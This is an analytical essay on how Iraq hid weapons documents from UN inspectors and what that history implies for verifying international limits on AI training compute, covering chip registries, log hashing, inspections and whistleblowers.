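Mahdi Obeidi had hidden far more valuable material in his Baghdad garden. From 1987 he ran Iraq's programme to enrich uranium with gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the lighter uranium from the heavier. In 1991 he buried the centrifuge designs and several key components there in a 50-gallon barrel. The Los Angeles Times' *Iraq’s ‘Nuclear Mastermind’ Tells Tale of Ambition, Deceit* (2004), based on an interview with him, places the barrel under a lotus tree, while the first news reports said a rose bush.

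Over the years, Obeidi lied to the inspectors repeatedly, destroyed evidence, and once ran out of a back door during a surprise inspection and hid behind a wall for hours. When IAEA inspectors interviewed him again in 2002, he did not mention the barrel.

After the invasion, Obeidi feared arrest because he was number 66 on a classified American list of wanted Iraqis. He called David Albright, a former IAEA inspector in Washington, who helped him trade the barrel for refuge in the United States. He began handing over the contents in May 2003, and the CIA (2003) announced the find on 26 June. Obeidi told the agency that the drawings and parts were a complete template for rebuilding a centrifuge programme. He also claimed that hiding them was part of a secret high-level plan to restart the nuclear weapons programme once sanctions ended.

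Accounts differ on who gave the order:

- CNN (2003) reported that both Qusay Hussein and Hussein Kamel had ordered him to hide the items.
- An unnamed US official told The Washington Times (2003) that the direction came from "Iraq's senior leadership".
- According to the CIA's *The Bomb in My Garden*, a review of Obeidi's memoir of the same name, he told the Americans that Kamel had ordered him to keep the plans and equipment, which he had already hidden.

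Kamel is the only person both detailed versions name, and an order from him is plausible given his part in hiding the weapons plants' papers that year. Qusay's role matters more for judging Iraq's conduct in 2002, because if he knew about the barrel, a man at the centre of the government knew that Iraq's declaration that December was incomplete. If only Kamel knew, his death in 1996 may have left Obeidi as the only person who could correct it. All these accounts seem to come from Obeidi, who had a strong interest in making his barrel sound important.

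According to Fox News' *White House, U.N. Nuke Agency Differ on Iraq Centrifuge Find*, the White House treated the find as support for its view that Iraq had concealed weapons programmes, while the IAEA took it as proof that Iraq had never revived its nuclear programme. These conclusions can both be right, because Obeidi had hidden banned parts, but someone would probably have dug up the best set of drawings if Iraq had restarted the programme. KSL reported that a US intelligence official conceded the barrel was not the "smoking gun" the government was looking for.

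Albright thought that even in 1991 Iraq had been many years from running a centrifuge plant. Obeidi had planned 50 machines and would have needed more than 1,000 to turn Iraq's low-grade uranium into bomb material. But the drawings would have saved a new team much of the early work, and they had become more important as the old team broke up. By 2003 less than a third of the centrifuge staff remained at the company that succeeded their group.

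The papers in Obeidi's garden would also have helped the inspectors, because they included some of the documents the IAEA lacked. In January 2003 the agency still listed Iraq's progress on centrifuges among its open questions and blamed the missing documents.

### Why a freeze could not reach them

An exclusion zone stops things from leaving a site, so it helps only if inspectors know of the site and either reach it or have it under observation while the evidence is still inside. The barrel had been buried for eleven years when the Council created the power to freeze sites, and Hassan's papers apparently dated mostly from before 1991. Freezing the laboratories where the two men had worked would have preserved only what was left there.

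The resolution allowed inspectors to search and freeze private homes, and a house with a few doors is easier to seal than a palace. But the inspectors did not know which homes to search. UNMOVIC's ground-penetrating radar might well have detected a metal barrel buried in a garden if inspectors had known where to use it.

Inspectors could not realistically have searched every home. UNSCOM had the names of more than 3,500 people connected with the chemical, biological and missile programmes, not counting nuclear staff such as Obeidi. UNMOVIC carried out about 550 inspections in its first three months in Iraq. At that rate, visiting each person's home once would have taken about 19 months and left no time for factories or depots. After the first few searches, the other scientists would have known to move their papers to a relative's house.

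Even if Boyd's aircraft had closed a zone covering two-thirds of the country for a day, the barrel would have stayed where it was and the inspectors would have been no closer to finding it.

The inspectors needed information from Iraqis, and Resolution 1441 let them interview people in private and take them abroad with their families. Few Iraqis accepted at first. The first two people the IAEA asked to interview alone insisted on having a government representative present, and in the end only two agreed to speak in private without a tape recording. The IAEA had worked out how to hold interviews abroad, with guarantees of asylum for those who wanted it, but it withdrew its staff on 17 March 2003, before holding any.

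## Why Iraq hid documents, from records captured after 2003

After the March 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched for the weapons that Iraq's missing documents had seemed to point to. It found no stockpile and judged that Iraq's banned capability was essentially gone by the end of 1991.

Iraq kept hiding documents for much longer. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Saddam Hussein personally ordered a committee in 1998 to purge records of past banned programmes from every establishment of the Military Industrialization Commission (MIC). Iraq was then demanding that the UN declare it disarmed, and those records might have helped its case.

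### Tapes, files and prisoners

Saddam recorded many of his meetings, and US forces captured the tapes in and around Baghdad. *A Survey of Saddam's Audio Files 1978–2001* (Woods, Palkki and colleagues, 2010) is based on summaries of more than 7,000 audio files and includes excerpts from 87 recordings. Researchers can use the tapes to compare what Saddam told the world with what he told his advisers.

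The tapes are least useful for the last years of Saddam's rule. Most date from 1983 to 1996, and very few survive from 2002 and 2003. Saddam came to believe that UN inspectors had bugged his palaces, so he increasingly met his advisers outdoors.

The written records have gaps too. Soldiers found some files in their original places, some in rooms piled with material awaiting destruction, and some in bags buried in a garden. Woods and colleagues think the regime's efforts to destroy papers on sensitive topics, including banned weapons, probably left major gaps. Historians therefore face a problem similar to UNSCOM's, because when they cannot find an order, they cannot tell whether it was never given or the record of it was destroyed.

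Even a genuine tape can mislead, because Saddam's advisers sometimes lied to him. At a 2010 event at the Washington Institute, the historian Amatzia Baram said the advisers believed that to survive, they must never give him bad news.

The third source is interviews with captured officials, who had reasons to please their questioners or protect themselves. One missile official said that Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, the minister in charge of the MIC, had told him to stop work on a converted missile and destroy all evidence of the tests. Huwaysh denied saying this.

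### Orders to clear the files

The evidence includes several instructions to hide or remove papers. All but the second come from the Iraq Survey Group.

| Date | Who gave the order | What staff had to hide or remove |
|---|---|---|
| Before UN visits | Qusay Hussein and the leaders of Special Security | Saddam's orders, war plans, staff lists, and papers on his family, prisoners and human rights abuses |
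| March 1997 | The Iraqi Intelligence Service, according to an unofficial translation | Papers linking it to the MIC, the atomic energy organisation and banned weapons |
| After July 1998 | Saddam | Records of past banned programmes at all MIC establishments |
| Undated | Huwaysh | Papers that would reveal illegal purchases of conventional arms |
| January 2003 | Republican Guard commanders, after a warning from the government | Any remaining evidence of old banned weapons |

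A US Army summary of the March 1997 order confirms that an intelligence directorate called M6 wrote to general managers because inspectors were trying to learn what the symbols of its departments meant, but the summary does not mention clearing files. The Black Vault, a website that collects government records, lists the summary with the captured Arabic original on its page *The Iraqi Perspectives Project*.

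That part comes from an English translation on Captain's Quarters, an American political blog. In this version, dated 23 March 1997, M6 told managers to go through all their records and remove papers about tracking the inspectors and anything connected with restricted weapons programmes, including research, manuals and commercial offers. A special committee would destroy the material or move it to a "substitute location", and another directorate would check disks and microfilm. Managers had a week to report back.

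The opening of the translation matches the Army's summary, so it is probably a translation of the same memo, but its exact words are weak evidence. Even if accurate, the translation does not establish the blog's conclusion that Iraq was still running banned programmes in 1997. It refers to traces of chemical, biological or radioactive material "previously used or stored", which would fit a clean-up after old work.

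The 1998 purge is better documented. It came after inspectors found the air force document on chemical bombs in July of that year. Hossam Mohammed Amin, head of the National Monitoring Directorate, blamed a lazy brigadier, who had had more than an hour to hide the document while the inspectors waited at the entrance. A court sent the brigadier to prison.

Amin's directorate, Iraq's official link with the inspectors, ran the purge. It destroyed spare copies of documents that Iraq had already declared, which did little harm, and continued to hide others that would cause new trouble with the UN. Some financial papers seemed too valuable to destroy and too controversial to declare, so an intelligence agent kept them in a lockbox.

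### Keeping the knowledge to rebuild

The Iraq Survey Group strongly emphasised Saddam's wish to restart his weapons programmes once sanctions ended, but it found no written plan to do so. According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, his lieutenants understood the goal from their long association with him and from his occasional remarks. Two scientists also remembered a 1993 speech in which Hussein Kamel told a large audience of weapons scientists that the work would resume and expand when the inspectors left.

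A wish to preserve weapons knowledge explains the early hiding well. In 1991 Hussein Kamel had the weapons plants collect their "know-how" documents for safekeeping, and Mahdi Obeidi buried his centrifuge drawings. Iraq could have burned the documents and drawings if it had wanted only to hide its past.

But Saddam himself may have wanted scientists to memorise plans rather than keep documents. His secretary, Abed Hamid Mahmud, wrote in detention that Saddam told scientists in 1991 to "preserve plans in their minds". Tariq Aziz, the former deputy prime minister, said Saddam did not want people to keep documents that could be exposed. Jaffar, who had run the nuclear programme, thought that keeping the scientists in Iraq was the only step the country took to prepare for a restart. These accounts are hard to reconcile with Kamel's archive, unless Kamel went further than Saddam wanted or the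 surviving officials found it convenient to blame the archive on Kamel, who was dead.

The explanation that Iraq hid documents so it could restart its weapons programs is much weaker after 1995. Officials burned about a quarter of the hidden archive and gave the rest to the UN, which they would not have done if they expected to need the papers. The 1998 purge also targeted records that would cause trouble. Financial papers might have helped Iraq find useful suppliers again, but they would not have contained instructions for building a centrifuge.

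### Admitting only what inspectors knew

*Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter that draws on the captured recordings and the CIA's later reviews, offers a different motive. It argues that Iraqi leaders feared each new admission would bring more punishment, so they tried to admit only what their opponents already knew. In spring 1991 Kamel told Jaffar, who was preparing the nuclear declaration, "Don't write about anything except the activities that are known already."

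A recording from May 1995 shows the leadership weighing the same choice over biological weapons. Aziz wanted to admit that Iraq had had a programme. He told Saddam that the large gap in Iraq's account frustrated Russia and France, which could not argue for easing sanctions while it remained. Kamel asked whether it was better to announce the programme or "stay secretive", and advised against revealing that Iraq had put the agents into weapons. In its declaration of 1 July, Iraq followed both men's advice, admitting the programme but denying that it had put the agents into weapons.

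Kamel fled five weeks later. By 14 August Amin had written a report on which programmes Kamel knew about and which of them Iraq had not declared. Officials then admitted much of what they had denied, presumably because Kamel could now reveal it anyway.

This motive may also explain why Iraq's records for Scud propellant were missing, which had made UNSCOM suspect that Iraq was keeping missiles. After 2003 the CIA concluded that Iraq had hidden the records because they would show that it had made its own oxidiser before 1991. If so, their absence was weak evidence that Iraq still had missiles.

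Officials gave a similar reason for withholding the air force document. Amin told the Iraq Survey Group that Iraq would not declare anything that recorded its use of chemical weapons, because Iran might sue over its dead and injured. Iraq could have feared a lawsuit over bombs it dropped in the 1980s even if it had none left. Aziz said the details of how and when Iraq had delivered the weapons were sensitive, and called the document a matter of national security.

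*Sanctions with Inspectors* calls the underlying problem the "assurance dilemma": a threat is likely to change a government's behaviour only if the government believes giving in will end the punishment. In August 1991 Saddam complained to his advisers that he had given the Americans everything and received "not even a piece of bread" in return.

That recording is weaker evidence than it looks, because Saddam had not yet tested whether full disclosure would bring relief. Iraq had destroyed many weapons by then, but it was still denying its work on a nuclear bomb and hiding its entire biological weapons programme.

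By the late 1990s Saddam had better grounds for the complaint. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, said Washington did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. In October 1998 Congress made it US policy to seek the removal of Saddam's government. Iraq could then expect little from the United States in return for disclosing more documents. This helps explain why Iraq stopped cooperating, but it is a weaker explanation for why officials kept purging records.

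### Protecting Saddam

A former senior official told the Iraq Survey Group that Saddam was convinced inspectors could pinpoint his location for American bombers. The official said this was why Saddam ordered staff to keep inspectors out of a Ba'th Party headquarters in late 1998, and that the building held nothing he needed to hide.

The instructions to Special Security fit this fear, because the papers its officers had to conceal would have helped an enemy find Saddam, plan a coup or prosecute his officials. Some officers took the papers home and brought them back after the inspectors had gone. To an inspector, this would have looked the same as hiding weapons files.

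The most convincing explanation for the confrontations of 1996 to 1998 is that the security services cleared files from their offices to protect the president. UNSCOM searched the services because it believed they had moved weapons material, as they had in the early 1990s. It then took the missing files as a further sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, and asked to search more sites of the same kind.

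Saddam may also have misjudged what his opponents knew. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2010) argues that he knew the state of his own weapons programmes and thought the United States must know it too. If so, he would probably have seen a search of his bodyguards' offices as spying.

Concern for Saddam's safety does not explain all of the concealment. Factory records from the 1980s could hardly have revealed where he slept, yet Kamel hid them in 1991 and Saddam had them purged in 1998.

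### Deterring Iran

Perhaps the best-known explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he still had chemical weapons. RFE/RL reported that Charles Duelfer, who headed the Iraq Survey Group, told a US Senate committee in 2004 that Saddam had deliberately kept his position ambiguous, mainly to deter Iran. Saddam and his cousin Ali Hassan al-Majid, known as Chemical Ali, indicated in custody that this had been the policy.

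*Sanctions with Inspectors* finds no new evidence in the Iraqi records that Iraq was deliberately ambiguous about its weapons. Woods and colleagues think such ambiguity probably played some part, alongside poor record keeping, fear of revealing targets, and the difficulty of proving that any industrial country has no secret biological programme.

Few of the tapes cover the last years, so the absence of any talk of a bluff is weaker evidence than it might be. But other evidence also suggests that bluffing was not the main reason Iraq hid documents. Iraq insisted for years that it had no banned weapons and demanded that the UN agree. In a recorded private meeting in late 1998, Saddam worried that his own comrades might think he had hidden something. "We have nothing; not even one screw," he told them.

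The air force document suggested that Iraq might have thousands more chemical bombs left than it had declared, so officials who wanted to make Iran nervous had little reason to hide it. Amin said Iraq kept it secret because Iran might use it in court.

Fear of Iran more plausibly explains why Saddam wanted banned weapons again than why he would have pretended to still have them. The Iraq Survey Group called Iran the main motive for that ambition, and senior officials agreed that Iran was Iraq's principal enemy. Detained officials may have confused his wish for future weapons with a pretense of already having them. Saddam, in custody, also had a reason to favor the claim that he had been bluffing, because it made years of failed diplomacy look like a strategy.

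### Contradictory orders

In *Cheater's Dilemma*, the political scientist Braut-Hegghammer (2020) looks at the people who had to carry out Iraq's plan, whereas the explanations so far mostly treat Iraq as a single actor. She argues that the leadership had no good choice, because further revelations and further denial both made it unlikely that the UN would lift sanctions. The leadership also could not rely on its subordinates to do what it wanted, which economists call a principal-agent problem.

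Iraqi officials behaved as if they had something to hide even after Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995, according to a notice for one of Braut-Hegghammer's talks in the Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*. Subordinates feared that a new disclosure would anger Saddam even if he had authorised it.

The Iraq Survey Group's interviews show why officials might have been afraid. From 1996, weapons scientists could be executed for keeping documents at home. In 1998, a brigadier went to prison because inspectors found a document he had failed to hide. An official who came across an old file and handed it to his superiors risked being asked why he still had it, so burning it may have seemed safer. He could have done that without an order, and nobody would have recorded it.

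The National Monitoring Directorate also had contradictory duties. It enforced the UN's rules inside Iraq, and once destroyed missile equipment that the MIC had rebuilt in violation of them, but it also hid documents from the UN. The MIC came to see the directorate as an obstacle and ran its own deception campaign to hide purchases of dual-use goods from it. So when the directorate told inspectors that it had given them everything, it may sometimes have been lying and may sometimes not have known that the claim was false.

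*Sanctions with Inspectors* accepts much of this but argues that Braut-Hegghammer puts too much blame on Iraqi mismanagement. It holds the United States partly responsible because it never made a believable promise to end sanctions. The two accounts mostly address different questions. American policy helps explain why Saddam saw little to gain from candour, while internal fear and confusion explain why officials concealed things even when he wanted them to be candid. The chapter acknowledges that its theory cannot explain why Saddam let inspectors back in 2002, when he had even less reason to trust Washington.

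No single motive explains the concealment over the whole period. The wish to rebuild best fits the 1991 archive. Fear of revealing past work was a motive from the first declaration to the 1998 purge, and concern for Saddam's safety mattered most once inspectors began to search his security services. Iran probably influenced Saddam's hopes for the future more than it influenced his officials' decisions to hide papers.

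### What UNSCOM got right in 1998

UNSCOM correctly told the Security Council in June 1998 that Iraq was still withholding documents and that senior officials were directing the concealment. Within weeks of the briefing, Saddam Hussein had ordered a purge of documents, and the office that answered UNSCOM's questions was carrying it out.

A 2004 CIA review seems to contradict this. It concluded that Iraq's major concealment operations had ended in 1995, and that the handover at the chicken farm was a genuine attempt to come clean while saving face. That may be true of the large operations to hide equipment and whole archives, but it is too generous about the documents, given the lockbox and the purge.

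UNSCOM was wrong to think that the hidden papers would probably lead it to hidden weapons. The Iraq Survey Group could not rule out that a few weapons remained in 2003, but it found no sign of a militarily significant stock. Some of the papers recorded old weapons work, as UNSCOM suspected, while others concerned prisoners, arms smuggling or the president's family. Inspectors locked out of a building could not tell which kind was being burned inside.

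The error was understandable because Iraq had lied about every one of its weapons programmes, and in 1991 and 1995 hidden papers had revealed undeclared weapons work. Amir al-Saadi, Saddam's science adviser, quoted an Arabic proverb about this, "You overlook many truths from a liar." In a January 2006 review of its mistakes, the CIA blamed analysts for failing to look at Iraq's behaviour "through an Iraqi prism", according to beSpacific's *National Security Archive FOIA Request Surfaces WMD Document*.

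The Security Council had required full disclosure, so UNSCOM could demand the documents even if it was wrong about the weapons. Iraq violated that requirement by withholding a file, whether the file described a hidden bomb or one that crews had blown up in 1991.

By 2003 even an attempt to comply could look like concealment. In February Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told the United Nations that Iraq was obstructing the inspectors, and cited as proof an intercepted conversation in which one Republican Guard commander told another to remove the words "nerve agents" wherever they appeared. Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts* reports that a later Pentagon study, based on captured records, found that he had misinterpreted the conversation. Amin had warned Guard leaders on 25 January that the government would hold them responsible for anything the inspectors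 found, and commanders had set up committees to make sure their units kept no evidence of old weapons.

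## What AI verification would face from an uncooperative state

Most proposals for international AI agreements would limit how states use computing power. Developers train an AI model by running huge numbers of calculations on thousands of specialised chips in a data centre. Training produces the model's weights, a file of numbers that anyone with enough chips can run. An agreement might ban training runs above a certain size, and inspectors would have to check that nobody had carried one out.

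Inspectors verifying an AI agreement would depend on records even more than the inspectors in Iraq did. An expert who saw a calutron magnet on a truck knew what it was for, but an AI chip looks the same whether it is training a banned model or answering customers' questions, and both jobs consist of the same basic arithmetic. To learn what a chip was doing last month, inspectors would need the operator's logs, code or saved copies of the model, and a state that had broken the agreement would have good reason to hide or destroy them.

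### What the proposals ask states to keep

Early proposals borrowed from nuclear inspection. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sketched an international agency to oversee national rules on AI, including usage reports from large data centres and a registry of advanced chips. Inspectors would compare the reports with what they found on site. The plan assumed that data centres would keep usage records, and if a state broke the rules, the response would mainly be to cut off its supply of chips.

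Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask how the United States and China could check on each other if either might spend billions of dollars cheating. Many of the methods they survey need the inspected state to take part but do not assume that it tells the truth. For example, operators would keep a registry of their chips' work, including training data, settings and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Inspectors would choose a few segments of a declared run, repeat them in a data centre that both sides trusted, and check whether the results matched.

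This method can catch a false record but does little about a missing one, because inspectors cannot repeat a computation without its checkpoints and code. The survey also describes an account much like UNSCOM's material balance. The operator adds up the hours its chips could have worked, subtracts the hours that inspectors have verified, and shows that too few remain for a banned run. Every lost record increases the remainder. Scher and Thiergart do not cover what should happen if the remainder is too large, because they left enforcement out of their study.

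They also describe measures that need no logs, such as inspectors requiring cabling that joins chips in groups of about 128, with only slow links between groups. Each group could still run models that answer users' questions but would be of little use in a large training run. Inspectors could confirm the cabling with cameras and site visits. Better methods of training over slow links would weaken the measure.

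The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, has published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations to stop anyone from building an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. A state would need advance approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations and would have to show officials all the code and data. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip that the draft uses as its unit, would have to be in a declared and monitored building.

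By the draft's estimates, the records would need to be nearly complete to rule out a banned run. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and about 278,000 of them would be enough to reach the 10²⁴ limit, so the operator would have to account for more than 96 percent of those chip-hours. For a data centre ten times as large, the figure would be more than 99.6 percent. In Iraq's account of its missile fuel, the entry without documents was 17 percent of the total.

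The draft protects chips much better than records. States would have to register their clusters within 120 days, with serial numbers where available, and update the register every 90 days. They could not destroy chips without oversight, and even a broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction. So a state could not account for missing chips by saying it had scrapped them in secret, as Iraq did with its missiles. But the draft has no matching duty to preserve logs, code or weights once someone calls for an inspection. The Security Council's 1991 resolutions had a similar gap.

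The draft does set consequences for missing evidence. Officials could refuse to permit a training run if a state did not give them enough access to its data. If they could not establish that chips were doing only permitted work, the state would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) compares eight proposals, including both of these. Six provide for challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a site because someone suspects a violation. Five protect whistleblowers, and only three include re-running declared work. Koopmanschap and Barten do not assume that operators' logs will always be conclusive, and like the draft they fall back on switching off the chips. They leave open what should happen after inspectors detect a violation, and how the United States and China would each check that the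 other was enforcing the rules at home.

### Weaker inspections than Iraq faced

Iraq had lost a war, could not freely sell its oil, and had American surveillance aircraft overhead. The Security Council could threaten it with force. An agreement on advanced AI would have to include the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons and can veto any Security Council resolution. The draft is an attempt at terms that such states might accept.

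| | Iraq, from November 2002 | Draft AI agreement, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides to inspect a suspected site | The inspectors | The United States and China, by consensus |
| Warning | None | Up to 24 hours |
| Control of the site | Inspectors could freeze all movement | Officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it |
| Who approves the team | The UN inspectorates | The inspected state and the state that asked for the inspection |
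| Limit on inspections | None | 20 a year in each state's territory |
| Duty to preserve records | Iraq could not destroy banned records | No express duty |

The biggest difference from UNSCOM is the consensus rule, which would let China or the United States block an inspection on its own territory. If Iraq had held such a veto, inspectors would probably never have reached the parking lot in September 1991.

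The limit of 20 is also low compared with the more than 550 inspections that UNMOVIC carried out in about three months. The comparison is imperfect because many of those inspections were at declared sites, where the draft would allow continuous monitoring. Still, a state with many suspicious buildings could expect inspectors to see only a few of them each year.

Scher and colleagues try to make up for this by having the United States and China each check independently, using satellites and other intelligence. Each state would promise not to interfere with the other's surveillance or deliberately conceal activities from it. If a state saw credible evidence that another was trying to build superintelligence, it could act alone, first with measures such as sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes.

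The bombing of Iraq in December 1998 has been cited as a precedent for such action, but it is a discouraging one because the strikes recovered no records and UN inspectors did not return for almost four years. Bombing a nuclear-armed state would be far more dangerous, so a threat to bomb one over a missing log would be hard to believe.

In other ways an AI agreement could start from a better position. Iraq had its terms imposed on it and came to doubt that disclosure would ever end the sanctions. States that negotiated an AI agreement could settle what records to keep before any dispute arose. They would also continue to benefit from complying, since they could keep buying and using advanced chips as long as their accounts were in order. A state that wanted its rival to keep to the limits would have reason to show that it was doing the same. These incentives would be weakest for a state that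 thought a secret project could give it a decisive lead.

### How quickly digital evidence can disappear

In 1991 Iraq needed a column of heavy vehicles to move its calutron parts, and even its papers took trucks. Model weights can leave through a cable. A model with a trillion weights, each taking up one byte, fills one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A link that carries 10 gigabits, or 10 billion bits, per second would need 800 seconds to send it:

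8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000 = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

Large data centres often have faster connections. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives 100 gigabits per second as typical for a link to the outside world, which would cut the time to 80 seconds. Real transfers take somewhat longer because disks and network equipment slow them down. Erasing a file can be faster still, because the data does not have to be sent anywhere.

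In September 1997, inspectors waited 50 minutes outside a building in Baghdad while people inside burned papers. In the 24 hours allowed in the draft agreement, a state could send 108 one-terabyte models over the slower link. The draft lets officials search people and vehicles leaving a suspected site, which would have been useful at Falluja, but it has no clause on cutting or recording the site's network connections.

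A state could also violate the limit quickly. Iraq worked on enriching uranium for years, which gave satellite analysts and suppliers many chances to notice. By the draft's estimates, 10,000 H100s could reach the banned 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours. Inspectors who got in a day after asking might arrive when the run was nearly over.

The building is much harder to move. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres of this size if nobody is trying to hide them, but that smaller ones are much harder to detect. If a state is hiding its data centres, they think inspectors could not fully rule out secret ones with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although one with close to 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

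Finding a data centre shows what a state could do there, but not what it has done. Inspectors had the same problem with the stripped buildings at Tuwaitha.

Digital records are also easier to forge. An operator can backdate a log without leaving a physical trace like the pebbles on the boxes at the chicken farm. But inspectors can copy digital records as easily as the state can. Nobody counted the pages of Iraq's archive before soldiers burned part of it, whereas a computer can list and copy a digital archive of that size in minutes.

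### Evidence outside the state's control

Cankaya and colleagues propose using hashes to reveal later changes to records. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash, and nobody can practically reconstruct the file from the hash alone.

Devices on every cable into and out of a data centre would calculate hashes of the traffic. They would send only the hashes to the other side, which would record when they arrived. The operator would have to store the traffic itself for as long as the agreement required. Later, inspectors would pick hashes at random and ask for the data behind them. A secure facility would check that the data matched and that the work was permitted, without showing the contents to the inspectors.

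Random checks can be effective even if inspectors look at only a tiny share of the records. If an operator has falsified or deleted a fraction *p* of them, the chance that *k* checks will find at least one is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If one record in a thousand is bad, 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of finding one, however many records there are in total.

Hashes show that deleted data existed, when it passed through the cable, and that the operator can no longer produce it, but they cannot recover the data. With a similar record in September 1991, the inspectors would have known which pages Iraq had removed.

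Hashes would also make missing records much stronger evidence of cheating. In the earlier example with invented numbers, missing records raised an inspector's suspicion of Iraq only from 50 to 53 percent. Suppose instead that honest operators must keep backups and lose a requested record only 2 percent of the time, while cheats fail to produce it 90 percent of the time. A missing record would then raise suspicion from 50 to about 98 percent.

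Nobody has tested a complete version of the design, and it works only if inspectors can be sure that the data centre has no other connection to the outside world. It records what enters and leaves, but not every calculation inside. It also does not cover data centres that the state has not declared.

Chips could provide another record. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a method in which a chip signs a certificate confirming which code and data produced a model, and a limited version of this method already exists. If another state held a copy of the certificate, deleting the original would achieve little. The paper also discusses tamper-proof chips that would block banned work even in a hidden data centre. These would depend least on the state's cooperation, but engineers still face major difficulties in making them.

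A complete copy in another country would be the safest record and the hardest for a state to accept. The draft agreement only partly provides for such copies. Its technical body could ask for checkpoints and the finished model from any approved training run above 10²² operations, and it would pass all its information to the United States and China. But inspectors could not take data or storage devices out of the building where the training took place. States might be more willing to leave encrypted copies in a neutral country and keep the keys themselves. A state could still withhold a key, but everyone would know which file it was withholding.

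Suppliers' records helped UNSCOM count Iraq's imported Scuds. Sales records could similarly help inspectors count AI chips, because the industry is concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million, enough to fill ten data centres of 100,000 chips each.

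Smuggling explains part of the gap. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and a million H100s have probably reached China illegally. China also makes some of its own AI chips, and the records of those sales are in China. UNSCOM had the same difficulty with missile parts made in Iraq. Sales records also show only who bought a chip, so someone still has to find it.

Whistleblowers can reveal sites that satellites miss and logs that an operator has deleted. Hussein Kamel's defection in 1995 led Iraq to produce more documents than four years of requests had. The draft would require states to protect people who report hidden chips, banned training or false declarations. It would also cancel any secrecy contract that barred them from reporting, and offer them and their families asylum and safe travel. A secret project would need many skilled people, and some of them might share the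 fears that led to the agreement.

Iraq also shows that an offer of asylum may achieve little on its own, since few scientists there would even agree to a private interview. A government that controls its borders can stop a witness from leaving and can punish relatives the offer does not cover.

Informants can also be wrong or pass on forgeries, such as the supposed Iraqi letter that the IAEA received in 1995. If a whistleblower brought out a copy of data that had passed through a monitored cable, inspectors could in principle confirm that it was genuine by checking it against the hashes they already held.

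### Consequences for missing evidence

None of these measures forces a state to comply. The checks on exported chips in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) would likewise detect violations without enforcing the rules, though governments could use them to test methods for a later AI agreement. An agreement therefore needs to specify in advance what happens when a state cannot produce a record.

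Switching off the chips is the most promising consequence in the draft, because inspectors would only have to conclude that they could not verify what the chips were doing, not prove that the state had cheated. That would avoid the argument UNSCOM had with Iraq over the burden of proof. Unlike the embargo on Iraq, a shutdown could apply to one building and end as soon as the records were in order.

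But a shutdown cannot undo a finished training run, and by then the state may have copied the weights to another site. For past violations, the draft allows its Executive Council to demand more monitoring, make a state give up chips or call for sanctions. The Council's first members would be the United States and China, and they would make these decisions by consensus, so if one of them was the suspect, the other would probably have to act alone.

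### Secrecy, cost and false suspicion

Secrecy is probably the hardest objection to overcome. Scher and Thiergart think by the time states needed such an agreement, their AI code and weights might be as sensitive as the location of their nuclear weapons. Governments would also remember that US intelligence used UNSCOM's equipment to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

The designers reply that inspectors can learn whether a state has complied without seeing its secrets. In the system Cankaya and colleagues describe, the operator can watch the line to the other side and confirm that it carries only hashes. A trusted data centre could repeat a training segment and report only whether the result matched. This answer is good for hashes but weaker for repeated training, because the inspected state would have to let its code and weights into a building it did not fully control. Scher and Thiergart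 call for work on such buildings to start early and acknowledge that getting both sides to trust one would be difficult. For military data centres, the draft allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors, which would protect secrets but leave more room for cheating.

Cost is less of an obstacle for large data centres. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a few engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, and that storing the traffic would add very little to the cost of a modern data centre. Staff are more expensive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates periodic and surprise inspections as possible now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. The draft would reduce the work by moving smaller clusters into fewer buildings. If progress in AI made small clusters dangerous, inspectors would have to visit many more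 places, and costs would rise sharply.

False suspicion did great harm in Iraq, where UNSCOM took missing papers as a sign of hidden weapons. Honest data centres will lose records too, because disks fail and staff make mistakes. Even a complete log can appear inconsistent, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. A run that an operator declares as 10²⁵ operations may therefore have taken 50% more.

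States could reduce this problem by agreeing on how many backups operators must keep, what rate of loss is normal and how to count repeated calculations. Inspectors could then treat a single lost file differently from the loss of every log for the same week. If any lost record counted as proof of cheating, an honest engineer would have a reason to hide the loss or invent a replacement, much as fear may have led Iraqi officials to burn old files. Reporting a loss would be safer if the first led to extra checks and only continued losses led to a shutdown.
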